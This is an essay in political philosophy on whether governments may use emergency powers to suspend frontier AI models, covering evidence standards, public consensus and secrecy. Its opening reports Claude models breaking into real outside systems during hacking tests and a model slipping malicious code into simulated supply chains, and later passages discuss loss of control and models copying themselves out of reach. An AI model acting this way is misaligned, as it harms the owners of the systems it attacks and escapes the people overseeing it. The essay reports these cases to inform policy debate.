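Companies and governments have documented AI models doing harmful things that their operators did not intend. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside computer systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in British government simulations, the model attacked the software supply chain 29.2 percent of the time, creating fake identities and slipping malicious code into imitation open-source projects.

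These cases show that models can do damage, and they are some evidence that people may lose control of one. Concluding that people would be unable to regain control requires much stronger evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that AI systems were not yet capable of causing such an irreversible loss of control. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

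Two reviews by METR show that this rating leaves much unresolved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, guessed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and used only that report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

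METR saw much more private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI doing AI research was low for the models that existed on July 15, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Cotra calls the science of loss of control "nascent". She argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and cannot easily tell whether training has just taught models to pass the tests. Yet she reports that several researchers and industry leaders now think the risk is urgent enough to warrant slowing AI development.

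Surveys show the same disagreement. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5 percent. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or more. Only about 15 percent of those contacted answered, and they did so before the advances of the last three years. Their answers are also opinions about a future nobody has observed, so the median does not measure the risk.

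The claim that a particular model is about to escape control for good therefore fails the scientific consensus view. Whether a claim about escape passes the negative consensus view depends largely on its wording. It is a reasonable hypothesis that some model released in the next year or two could escape, and experts have not rejected it. A minister who said in August that one of Anthropic's July models was about to escape would have had much less support, since Anthropic and METR both judged the risk to be low. That claim probably fails the requirement that a claim have some support from research, so the negative consensus view is less permissive about specific claims than Reid's dilemma implies.

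### Whether an order would reduce the danger

An order can fail to help even when the danger is real. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the AI Security Institute, after testing GPT-5.5 earlier in 2026, concluded that recent gains in hacking were not limited to one family of models. If several companies sell models that can break into the same networks, suspending one model mostly moves its customers to the others. The institute has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so the public cannot yet tell whether a competitor's model would do as well.

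Delay has some value even if rivals catch up, because defenders can use the time to repair their systems. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency responded to the Zero Energy results by saying that organizations must reassess their resilience now. A suspension of a few weeks makes sense if hospitals use those weeks to install fixes, but much less sense if they don't, or if a better safeguard on the model would stop the same attacks.

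A ban on sales may be the wrong way to prevent loss of control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm is much less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from the company's internal use. The four break-ins Anthropic disclosed also happened during tests. If Anthropic is right, an order that stops customers from using a model but lets the company keep running it would leave most of the danger in place. An order that also stopped internal use would address the danger, but it would be far more intrusive, and officials would need inspectors to check compliance.

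The scientific consensus view would almost always rule out an emergency order at this step, since experts rarely agree in advance about what a new policy will do. The negative consensus view requires only a reasonable hypothesis. For an order about hacking, officials could provide one quickly by running the same test on the rival models still on sale.

### Gravity discounted by improbability

Officials who lack strong evidence may say that they do not need it when the possible harm is so great. American courts have accepted a version of this argument. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders for conspiring to teach and advocate the overthrow of the government. It adopted a formula from the appeals court judge Learned Hand, who asked whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified the restriction.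 In symbols, a government may impose a restriction when

p × G > C

where p is the probability of the harm, G is how bad it would be, and C is the cost of the restriction.

Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance that AI will kill all eight billion people. Then p × G is 0.001 × 8,000,000,000, or eight million expected deaths. Few restrictions would do as much harm as eight million deaths, so the formula would justify almost any of them, including seizing every AI company and banning AI research. A more careful version counts only the deaths that the restriction would prevent. Even then, an order that cut the chance of extinction from 0.1 to 0.09 percent would save 800,000 lives in expectation.

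When G is this large, the evidence hardly matters. At a probability of one in a million, the expected toll is still 8,000 deaths, and it falls below one death only when the probability is less than one in eight billion. No test of a new technology could show that a risk is that small, so a company could never prove its model safe enough. Opponents of emergency control could use the same calculation, so the result depends mostly on who imagines the worst disaster. They could claim a 0.1 percent chance that the suspended model would have helped prevent a pandemic that kills everyone, or that emergency control of AI will end in a permanent dictatorship.

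Rawls objected that Hand's formula treats free political speech as one social value to be weighed against others. He thought it read like a rule for maximizing the net sum of social advantages. Such a rule gives a distant harm the same weight as a near one if both are equally large and likely, so the formula dropped the requirement that the danger be close. Rawls thought this made the "clear and present danger" rule useless as a protection for political speech.

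Rawls's objection is about speech, so it does not stop officials from comparing costs and benefits when they regulate products, as aviation and drug regulators routinely do. It does rule out applying the same calculation to basic liberties. On his view, eight million expected deaths would not justify banning criticism of the government's AI policy; only a constitutional crisis could. Even for a commercial suspension, the official needs a value for p, the probability of catastrophe. Both the scientific and the negative consensus views require some evidence for that value, whereas Hand's formula can be applied to any number the official supplies.

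### Waiting until the danger is close

Justice Louis Brandeis had insisted on the requirement that Hand dropped. In his 1927 opinion in *Whitney v. California*, he allowed the government to suppress speech only if the harm might come before people could discuss the matter fully.

Rawls admitted that this demand can look irrational, and "sometimes even suicidal". With AI, the harm may become irreversible long before anyone dies, for example if a model copies itself to computers that nobody can find. Between April and December 2026, the best models went from beating a weakly defended network to beating a hardened one. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months, because AI that improves itself might gain dangerous abilities suddenly.

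Brandeis's reason for requiring the danger to be close partly answers this. He thought free discussion should come first whenever there is time for it, so a danger should count as imminent if the harm would become irreversible before a legislature or court could respond. If officials have good evidence that attackers will be able to shut down hospitals within three weeks, and parliament needs two months to pass a law, the danger is imminent. If officials expect attackers to gain that ability in three years, the danger is not yet imminent, however terrible the harm would be.

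This reading helps with dangers that officials can roughly date, such as an attack on a known weakness. It helps less with loss of control, because in any given month nobody can rule out that it will happen in the next. Every month then looks like the last chance to act, and an official could renew the emergency forever without learning anything new.

The reply that waiting may be fatal therefore supports a short order that gives a legislature time to act and testers time to work, but it does little to justify a long one. During a 45-day suspension, officials could test rival models, publish what they safely can, and let the company answer. If the results show that the model adds little danger, the negative consensus view would no longer support the order, just as it would no longer support cleaning the subway once scientists agreed that surfaces did not matter. If officials do none of this,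 they will still have only the original forecast when the 45 days end.

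## Is there an overlapping consensus on controlling AI?

Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, but most Americans want the government to do more to control it. Supporters of emergency powers cite this public agreement as a reason to act. How strongly it supports their case depends on what people agree about and why, which we can examine using Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus.

### Kinds of agreement

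In an overlapping consensus, people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles for their own moral reasons, without having to accept each other's. A Catholic may support freedom of religion because she thinks nobody can be forced into real faith, while an atheist may support it because he thinks people should run their own lives.

In *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) contrasted such a consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worth keeping. His example was the Catholics and Protestants of the sixteenth century. Both thought a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so they tolerated each other only because neither could win. People in an overlapping consensus would keep to the principles they share even if their own side became dominant.

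A poll is weaker evidence than either, because pollsters mostly record people's opinions, not their reasons. In a March 1942 poll, three months after Pearl Harbor, 93 percent of Americans approved of removing Japanese residents who were not citizens from the Pacific coast, and 59 percent also approved of removing American citizens of Japanese descent. The people facing removal could not have accepted this policy as free and equal citizens, however large the majority.

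Political parties can also compromise, each giving up part of what it wants. Rawls thought a theory of justice made this way would be political "in the wrong way", because it would be tailored to whichever interests happened to be strong.

In *Political Liberalism*, he measured a consensus in three ways:

1. Depth is how far down the shared reasons go. People may accept the same rule and nothing more, or they may also share the ideas behind it, such as the idea that citizens are free and equal.
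2. Breadth is how many questions the agreement covers. Citizens might agree about elections and free speech but not about wealth or work.
3. Specificity is how narrow the range of agreed principles is. Rawls expected a realistic consensus to center on a family of similar liberal theories, not on a single one.

The breadth of a consensus is the range of questions it covers, so an agreement shared by nine-tenths of a country can still be very narrow. Rawls was thinking of justice for a whole society, a much larger subject than AI, but his measures are still useful for asking whether people who want AI under human control also agree on who may stop a model, and on what evidence.

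### What Americans tell pollsters

In an October 2026 University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans, 76 percent said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 86 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans (*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, 2026). In a September poll of 2,140 adults, about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, with similar shares in both parties (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

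Polls show less agreement on who should control AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, who split between the tech industry (28 percent), state governments (26 percent) and Congress (24 percent). Only 11 percent chose the president, who took the lead on controlling AI in 2026. For *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts came first with 48 percent, 33 percent chose a new federal agency, and 17 percent trusted nobody on the list.

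MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports a different poll, in which 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. That is more than twice the share that picked an agency from Navigator's list, which suggests that many voters would accept an agency without preferring it to other means.

Wording also affects how much AI progress people seem willing to give up. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". For *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), the advocacy group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults to choose between more oversight and faster progress. Of these, 54 percent chose oversight, 23 percent chose speed and 23 percent were unsure.

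People also differ in what they fear about AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. People worried about misuse have reason to want limits on who can use a model, while those worried about AI agents have reason to want limits on what companies do with models in their own laboratories.

The clearest sign of low specificity comes from *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's poll of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. The three most popular approaches were heavily regulated development, regulation like that of pharmaceuticals and regulation like that of software. Many respondents must have supported both of the last two, even though in the United States drug makers must show that a product is safe and effective before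 they sell it and most software companies need no approval.

Agreement is no stronger across borders. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 55 percent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent who trusted the United States and 27 percent who trusted China.

### Coalitions with different reasons

Public statements are better evidence of an overlapping consensus than polls, because the people who sign them often give their reasons. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories who agree on little else, including Steve Bannon, once President Trump's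 chief strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called building superintelligence immoral, while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted the public to have a stronger say.

This comes closer than any poll to what Rawls had in mind. But the signatories disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that experts want to ban superintelligence. Tegmark also said that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That figure apparently counts everyone except the 5 percent who supported unregulated development, so it would include people who are happy for companies to build superintelligence under rules. The statement also does not specify who would enforce the prohibition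 or judge when scientists had reached a consensus.

In Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran both support the AI Kill Switch Act, but its supporters give very different reasons. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, Moran spoke of stewardship, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that good brakes would help American AI accelerate, and Connor Leahy of ControlAI called the bill a step toward dealing with the risk of extinction. Beall and Leahy may disagree once officials use the power to slow an American company down. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters wanted developers to be able to shut their systems down, but this does not show that voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to be able to order a shutdown.

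Pope Leo XIV made a religious argument for human control of AI in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, published on May 25, 2026. PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* reports that he also wanted developers to work for the common good rather than profit. Dhar's *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs* (2026) highlights his warning that people must never leave lethal and irreversible decisions to machines. A Catholic can accept this because they believe God gave human beings a special dignity, and a secular citizen can accept it because voters need someone to hold responsible for a killing. There may be an overlapping consensus of some depth on this point.

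The overlapping consensus does not extend to the procedure for controlling frontier models. Dhar thinks concern for human dignity requires public hearings and open review of decisions about these models. President Trump's June 2026 order, signed eight days after the encyclical appeared, set up a classified test instead.

### "Human control" in London and Beijing

Britain wants G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency, based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. Andy Burnham's four guardrails, published by the Prime Minister's Office, would require that "we" can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks, that independent experts check them, and that AI serves good purposes. The announcement does not define "we", which could mean the company, its home government or an international body.

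China's leaders use similar language. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and might even threaten human survival. An extract published by 求是网 as *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) calls for AI to remain under human control, but also for each state to choose its own way of governing it.

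The two governments may mean different things by "control". The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing worries less about AI going rogue than about people using it to tear society apart. For a one-party state, keeping humans in control can include controlling what citizens read. Burnham wants elected governments to shape AI, which the Chinese Communist Party could hardly endorse.

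The Qiushi essay acknowledges that agreement in principle does not automatically produce compatible rules, because Western countries start from individual rights while developing countries give more weight to the public interest and fair development. It also objects to countries that treat AI as a security matter and impose unilateral export controls. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that the essay does not call for slowing down and may not signal a change of policy.

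Trump said on November 20 that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Any such deal would be a modus vivendi, and Rawls used a treaty between rival states to illustrate the term. It could still be worth having. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in 1963 without sharing any principles of justice.

### The dissenters

People who defend open-weight models can agree that humans should control AI and still oppose a power to stop models, because more people control a model that anyone can download than one that a company and a minister can switch off. 周 (2026) writes in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* that businesses and universities can run leading Chinese models on their own servers without paying for a license, and that using these models costs a fraction of what comparable closed American ones cost. A hospital in Nairobi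 with its own copy of such a model would have kept its access on June 12, when Anthropic's customers everywhere lost Fable overnight.

The best reply is still that publication is irreversible. 周 reports that GLM-5.3, one of these Chinese models, beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of finding software flaws. But this result also supports the dissenters' argument, because it makes suspending an American model less useful.

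Other dissenters think that regulation will cause more deaths than it prevents. About 60 million people die each year. If AI eventually prevents a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay leads to six million more deaths, and a 45-day delay to about 740,000. Most people accept the premise that AI could do a great deal for medicine, and in the Bryson Gillette poll 83 percent called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI.

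This argument is strong against halting all AI research for years but weak against suspending one model, because researchers can continue with others and the suspension would delay medicine by far less than 45 days. The figure of a tenth is also a guess about the future, and the dissenters need to support it with evidence, just as officials need to support a forecast of catastrophe.

Many people object to the government itself. In a Fox News poll, 63 percent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Some of this distrust is partisan. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose 2026) cites a survey in which Democrats and independents were much less likely than Republicans to trust the federal government with AI, and suggests that Republican control of Washington explains the difference. Democrats and Republicans who would support an emergency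 power only under a president of their own party are in the same position as Rawls's sixteenth-century Catholics.

People who distrust every government have a more principled objection. A time limit and oversight by a judge might satisfy some of them, but a promise that current officials are honest will not. Anyone who supports an emergency power should therefore ask whether they would still support it if the politician they trust least held it.

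### What this means for legitimacy

Americans widely agree that people should stay in control of AI, and some hold this view for deep moral reasons. They do not agree on who may stop a model, and pollsters have rarely asked what evidence an official would need before stopping one.

The polls show support for the goal of human control, but they are not evidence that a particular model is dangerous, that suspending it would help, or that a minister has the authority to suspend it. A minister who cites them to defend an order is assuming that people who share the goal also agree with his decision.

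Disagreement about means does not make every AI control illegitimate. If it did, a divided country could never pass a law. Rawls asked whether reasonable citizens could accept the constitution and the reasons for a law, not whether they already favored the policy. Citizens who disagree about AI still largely agree that elected legislators should settle disagreements by debating and voting, and that the losers can try to reverse the result. Rawls called agreement limited to democratic procedures a constitutional consensus, and thought it could be a stage in moving from a modus vivendi to an overlapping consensus.

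A suspension law that passes narrowly after open debate can therefore be legitimate even though millions oppose it. An official who invents an emergency power bypasses the procedure that even his opponents accept. The low support for Congress in the Fox News poll does not change this, because voters were choosing who should oversee AI, and someone can want independent experts to do that while expecting Congress to appoint them.

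### Can an emergency create a consensus?

Agreement that AI needs care predates the events of 2026. In December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos, eight in ten voters in the Fox News poll preferred a careful approach to a rapid one. AI then became a higher priority for the public. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 21 percent in October 2026.

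Emergencies can produce sudden agreement on means, but it may not last. In October 2001 the US Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was using the act to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, a use that many legislators who voted for it had never agreed to. Congress ended the program two years later.

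Rawls thought a truce could grow into a consensus. Religious toleration began as a way to stop wars that nobody could win, and over generations people came to value it for its own sake. An emergency power over AI might earn support in the same way if people saw officials use it fairly, including against companies friendly to the government. But a single crisis is too short for that support to develop, so a government can't count on it.

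There are faster ways to find out what people would accept. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes a worldwide online consultation run by AI models, followed by live discussions and then citizens' assemblies, where ordinary people study and debate a question. She wants the results broken down by region so that organizers do not hide real disagreements to get a tidy global answer. She admits that the online stage would have limited legitimacy, because participants might not be representative and the models have values of their own.

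An assembly could consider questions that polls handle badly, such as whether a minister should be able to stop a model based on one government test. Its members would need to see what such a test looks like to judge this well, but the US government keeps its own test of frontier models classified.

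## Can a power with secret grounds be publicly justified?

Public reason requires officials to give reasons that citizens can examine, but making those reasons public is sometimes dangerous. Suppose government testers find that an AI model can break into the control systems of most dams. If officials publish the method to justify suspending the model, attackers will have it too. If they withhold it, citizens have only the officials' word that the danger exists.

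### Kant, Rawls and Thompson on publicity

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if announcing the principle behind it would defeat the action's purpose. One of his examples is a large state that plans to absorb a small neighbor. If it said so in advance, the small states would unite against it or a rival power would step in.

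Kant's test applies to principles, so it permits many secrets. Police can announce that they use unmarked cars and still catch speeding drivers, as long as nobody knows where the cars are. An official could likewise announce, "We will hide the details of an attack on hospital software until hospitals have fixed it," but could hardly announce, "We will suspend the models of companies that criticize us." Kant saw that a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide his principles, so openness does not prove that they are just.

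Rawls made publicity a condition of a just society. In *Political Liberalism* he wanted citizens to know the principles of justice that govern them, to share the general beliefs behind those principles, and to be able to find the full justification for them. He did not want people to support their institutions only because they are mistaken about how those institutions work. His condition applies to the principles for a whole society, so it does not require officials to publish every piece of evidence. But he also held in *A Theory of Justice* that the rule of law requires governments to make their laws known. Secret evidence may therefore be acceptable on Rawls's view, but a secret rule is much harder to defend.

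In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the American political theorist Dennis Thompson observes that some policies citizens would approve cannot work if officials carry them out in the open. He argues that officials may keep a secret if the decision to allow that kind of secret was itself public, a condition he calls "second-order publicity". Citizens or their representatives must actually have debated that decision, and it isn't enough that they would have agreed if asked. A legislature could meet this standard by debating whether officials may hide the details of dangerous AI capabilities, for how long, and who may check them.

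In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), Rahul Sagar doubts that this is enough, because an open debate about the rules for secrecy does not show whether officials are following them. Legislators and judges can check, but they often depend on the executive for information and usually have to work in secret too, so citizens have to trust the overseers as well as the officials. Sagar concludes that leaks are a necessary safeguard, though a poor one, because leakers may be partisan or wrong. He would excuse a leak only if it reveals a real abuse of power, rests on strong evidence, discloses no more than it must and does not endanger the public disproportionately.

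### The hydrogen bomb article

The 1946 Atomic Energy Act makes even a private citizen's ideas about nuclear weapons secret, a rule that became known as "born secret". In 1979 the Department of Energy used the rule in court to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article by Howard Morland. Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from encyclopedias, interviews and factory tours. He wanted to show that official secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons.

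In *United States v. The Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren blocked publication of a magazine article. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a country already trying to build the bomb. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would injure free speech, but wrongly allowing the article "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This is close to the argument that the gravity of a harm makes up for weak evidence, and it persuaded him even though the injunction restrained the press.

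Much of the evidence was secret. The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances, but the editors and Morland refused them because they would have had to keep what they read secret, so they were shut out of part of their own case.

The government's argument soon weakened. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports on bomb design that officials had mistakenly put on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped the case the next day. The injunction had lasted about six months, and no appeals court ever ruled whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

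The judge had ruled on a claim of secrecy that was partly false. The government could not have told him this because it did not know. Outsiders discovered it by investigating. Defenders of secrecy can fairly reply that an error about one article does not make bomb designs harmless. But a country that has a design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to get. Someone who learns a method for breaking a common form of encryption may need only computers, so the case for keeping such a method secret is stronger than it was for Morland's article.

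### The NSA and the cryptographers

The National Security Agency (NSA) makes and breaks codes for the US government. It had little competition at home until the 1970s, when university researchers began to publish good work on cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes. In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that a coming conference might violate arms export rules. On a lawyer's advice, Martin Hellman of Stanford University presented his students' papers himself, because he had tenure and presenting could have harmed their careers.

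In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and lifted it after a public outcry. That same year, Justice Department lawyers concluded that using the export rules to stop researchers from publishing was unconstitutional.

The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then argued in a public speech in 1979 that open publication could damage American code-breaking, and he asked the universities to talk. The American Council on Education convened a study group, which in 1981 recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication, with the right to refuse any changes. Davida, a member, published a dissent. The research the agency had worried about now protects online payments. Thompson's standard calls for an open debate roughly like the one among Inman, the study group and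 Davida.

Two other episodes show how little citizens can tell from the outside. When the government adopted a standard cipher in 1977, critics suspected that the NSA had changed the design to hide a back door. In 1994 an IBM designer revealed that the disputed parts protected the cipher against a powerful attack, which the designers had kept secret after talking to the agency. But documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 indicated that the NSA had put a back door into another standard, a method for generating random numbers. In both cases the agency would not share its reasons, and outsiders waited years to learn that they were good in the first case and bad in the second.

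### A secret threshold for frontier models

Early in 2026, the Stanford Emerging Technology Review noted that nobody had pushed to regulate basic cryptography research in several decades. Officials have since put much more of AI under secret rules, through the classified benchmark in the June executive order and the unpublished framework that followed. Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, foresaw that the public might never see the benchmark.

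Critics from different political camps object to this. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order does not define the "trusted partners" who get early access or specify how long their advantage lasts. The order also gave only officials and developers a role in writing the framework. One law firm advised companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of selection. The essay interprets the arrangement as a bargain that protects leading companies from competitors and gives the White House control over who gets the technology.

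Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, which is generally wary of regulation, supported much of the order. However, he warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that a review built on classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later", for example by pressuring developers over lawful content. The left-leaning Center for American Progress also fears that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says before they let a company release it.

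An official could answer that a published threshold would show foreign governments what American testers can detect, and that developers might train a model to score just below it. These are reasons to hide the test questions, but the government can still publish the standard, just as schools publish a syllabus and keep the exam paper secret. Britain's AI Security Institute published its Zero Energy results without giving attackers instructions. The United States could announce that the power covers any model that can take over a hardened network without human help.

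Officials also have no clear security reason to withhold the definition of a trusted partner or the length of the early-access period, since neither would help a hacker.

### The pause in cryptography research

On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to switch quickly to newer encryption because AI companies had found weaknesses in some current systems. The agency did not say which systems (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*), and US officials said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

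The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team in close contact with it, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. A Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) said the NSA had asked Google too. Its anonymous sources said that Anthropic paused in October and Google in November, and that the NSA was also considering security clearances for people doing sensitive work and a first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

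In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that both companies had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards, and both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. They did not mention a pause.

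The companies had consulted the government closely about what to disclose, so their statement does not independently confirm what the NSA said. But they had some reason to be candid about the danger, since their own systems depend on the same encryption.

The companies also cited an argument by Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. In her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), Goldwasser accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing a weakness while people still rely on the system, but she objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust a cipher because experts have tried to break it and failed, and that nobody can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country or a few companies. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products,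 but her argument doesn't depend on that.

Her distinction separates two kinds of secrecy that the word "pause" covers. Hiding a known method for a limited time easily passes Kant's test, since officials can announce that they are doing it, and on December 2 they more or less did. Telling researchers to stop looking for new methods needs a further reason, and the best one is the risk of theft. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to crack encryption. If the companies cannot guard their discoveries, each new one gives thieves more to steal.

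The pause may do serious harm, though. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

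OpenAI's Sam Altman thinks the government was right to claim this decision. He may be right that the government should decide rather than his company, but that leaves open whether an intelligence agency should do so privately or Congress should do so by law. Another of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Similarly, in 1987 the US government briefly imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by three Israeli researchers who had already presented their results at conferences. Temporarily withholding an attack method resembles a limit on publishing dangerous model weights, but forbidding people to read what they wrote comes much closer to restricting freedom of thought.

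Secrecy also left room for rumor. Faisal notes that people online speculated that Anthropic had broken RSA, a widely used form of encryption. It had not, but bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply that week. Defenders of the silence could say that an announcement in October would have sent hostile governments looking for the weaknesses before officials had any advice to give. That could justify some weeks of silence while the NSA prepared its guidance, but not permanent rules that nobody outside the companies and the agency had debated.

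### What each remedy lets the public know

Governments have several ways to keep a dangerous detail secret without asking citizens to trust the officials alone.

| Remedy | What the public learns | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors with security clearance | An outsider's verdict | That the inspector saw everything relevant and judged it well |
| Closed court with a special advocate | That a judge heard both sides, and who won | The evidence and much of the reasoning |
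| Delayed publication | The full evidence, at a later date | The grounds for the order until then |
| Published criteria with secret evidence | What officials must find before they act | That they found it |

Inspectors can do a lot if they are free to speak publicly. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation reads secret intelligence and publishes reports. In 2015 the reviewer, David Anderson, called the state of surveillance law "undemocratic, unnecessary and – in the long run – intolerable", and Parliament replaced much of that law the next year.

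Inspectors are less useful when their task is narrow. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the government decode them with stored keys. The cipher was secret, so officials invited five outside experts to study it, and they found no significant weakness. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, tested a device that used the same scheme and found that users could defeat the government's access. The experts had been right about the cipher, but the flaw was in another part of the system. Cleared inspectors of AI models would need to choose their own questions, including whether rival models on sale can do the same thing.

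In British deportation cases that rest on secret intelligence, a special advocate sees the evidence and argues for the person facing deportation, but generally cannot discuss the evidence with him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that in some cases the person must learn enough about the allegations to give his advocate useful instructions. An AI company is often better off, because it may have discovered the danger itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the encryption weaknesses. If it did not, it needs the same protection. In June, Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak in Fable. Customers and the public know less than the company in either case, so the advocate should represent them too.

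A closed court offers very little protection when no one argues against the government. From 2006, the American court that oversees intelligence surveillance secretly approved the collection of phone records after hearing only government lawyers. Congress let the court appoint outside advocates in 2015, two years after Snowden's leak, a sequence Sagar would have predicted.

Delayed publication suits software flaws, and security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Encryption is harder because some organizations will take years to switch to new encryption, and messages that someone has already recorded will remain vulnerable even then. Officials could therefore always say that it is too early to publish the method. They could publish other facts sooner, such as when the NSA made its request and what it asked for. Thompson worries that delay may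 give citizens the facts only when they can no longer change the decision.

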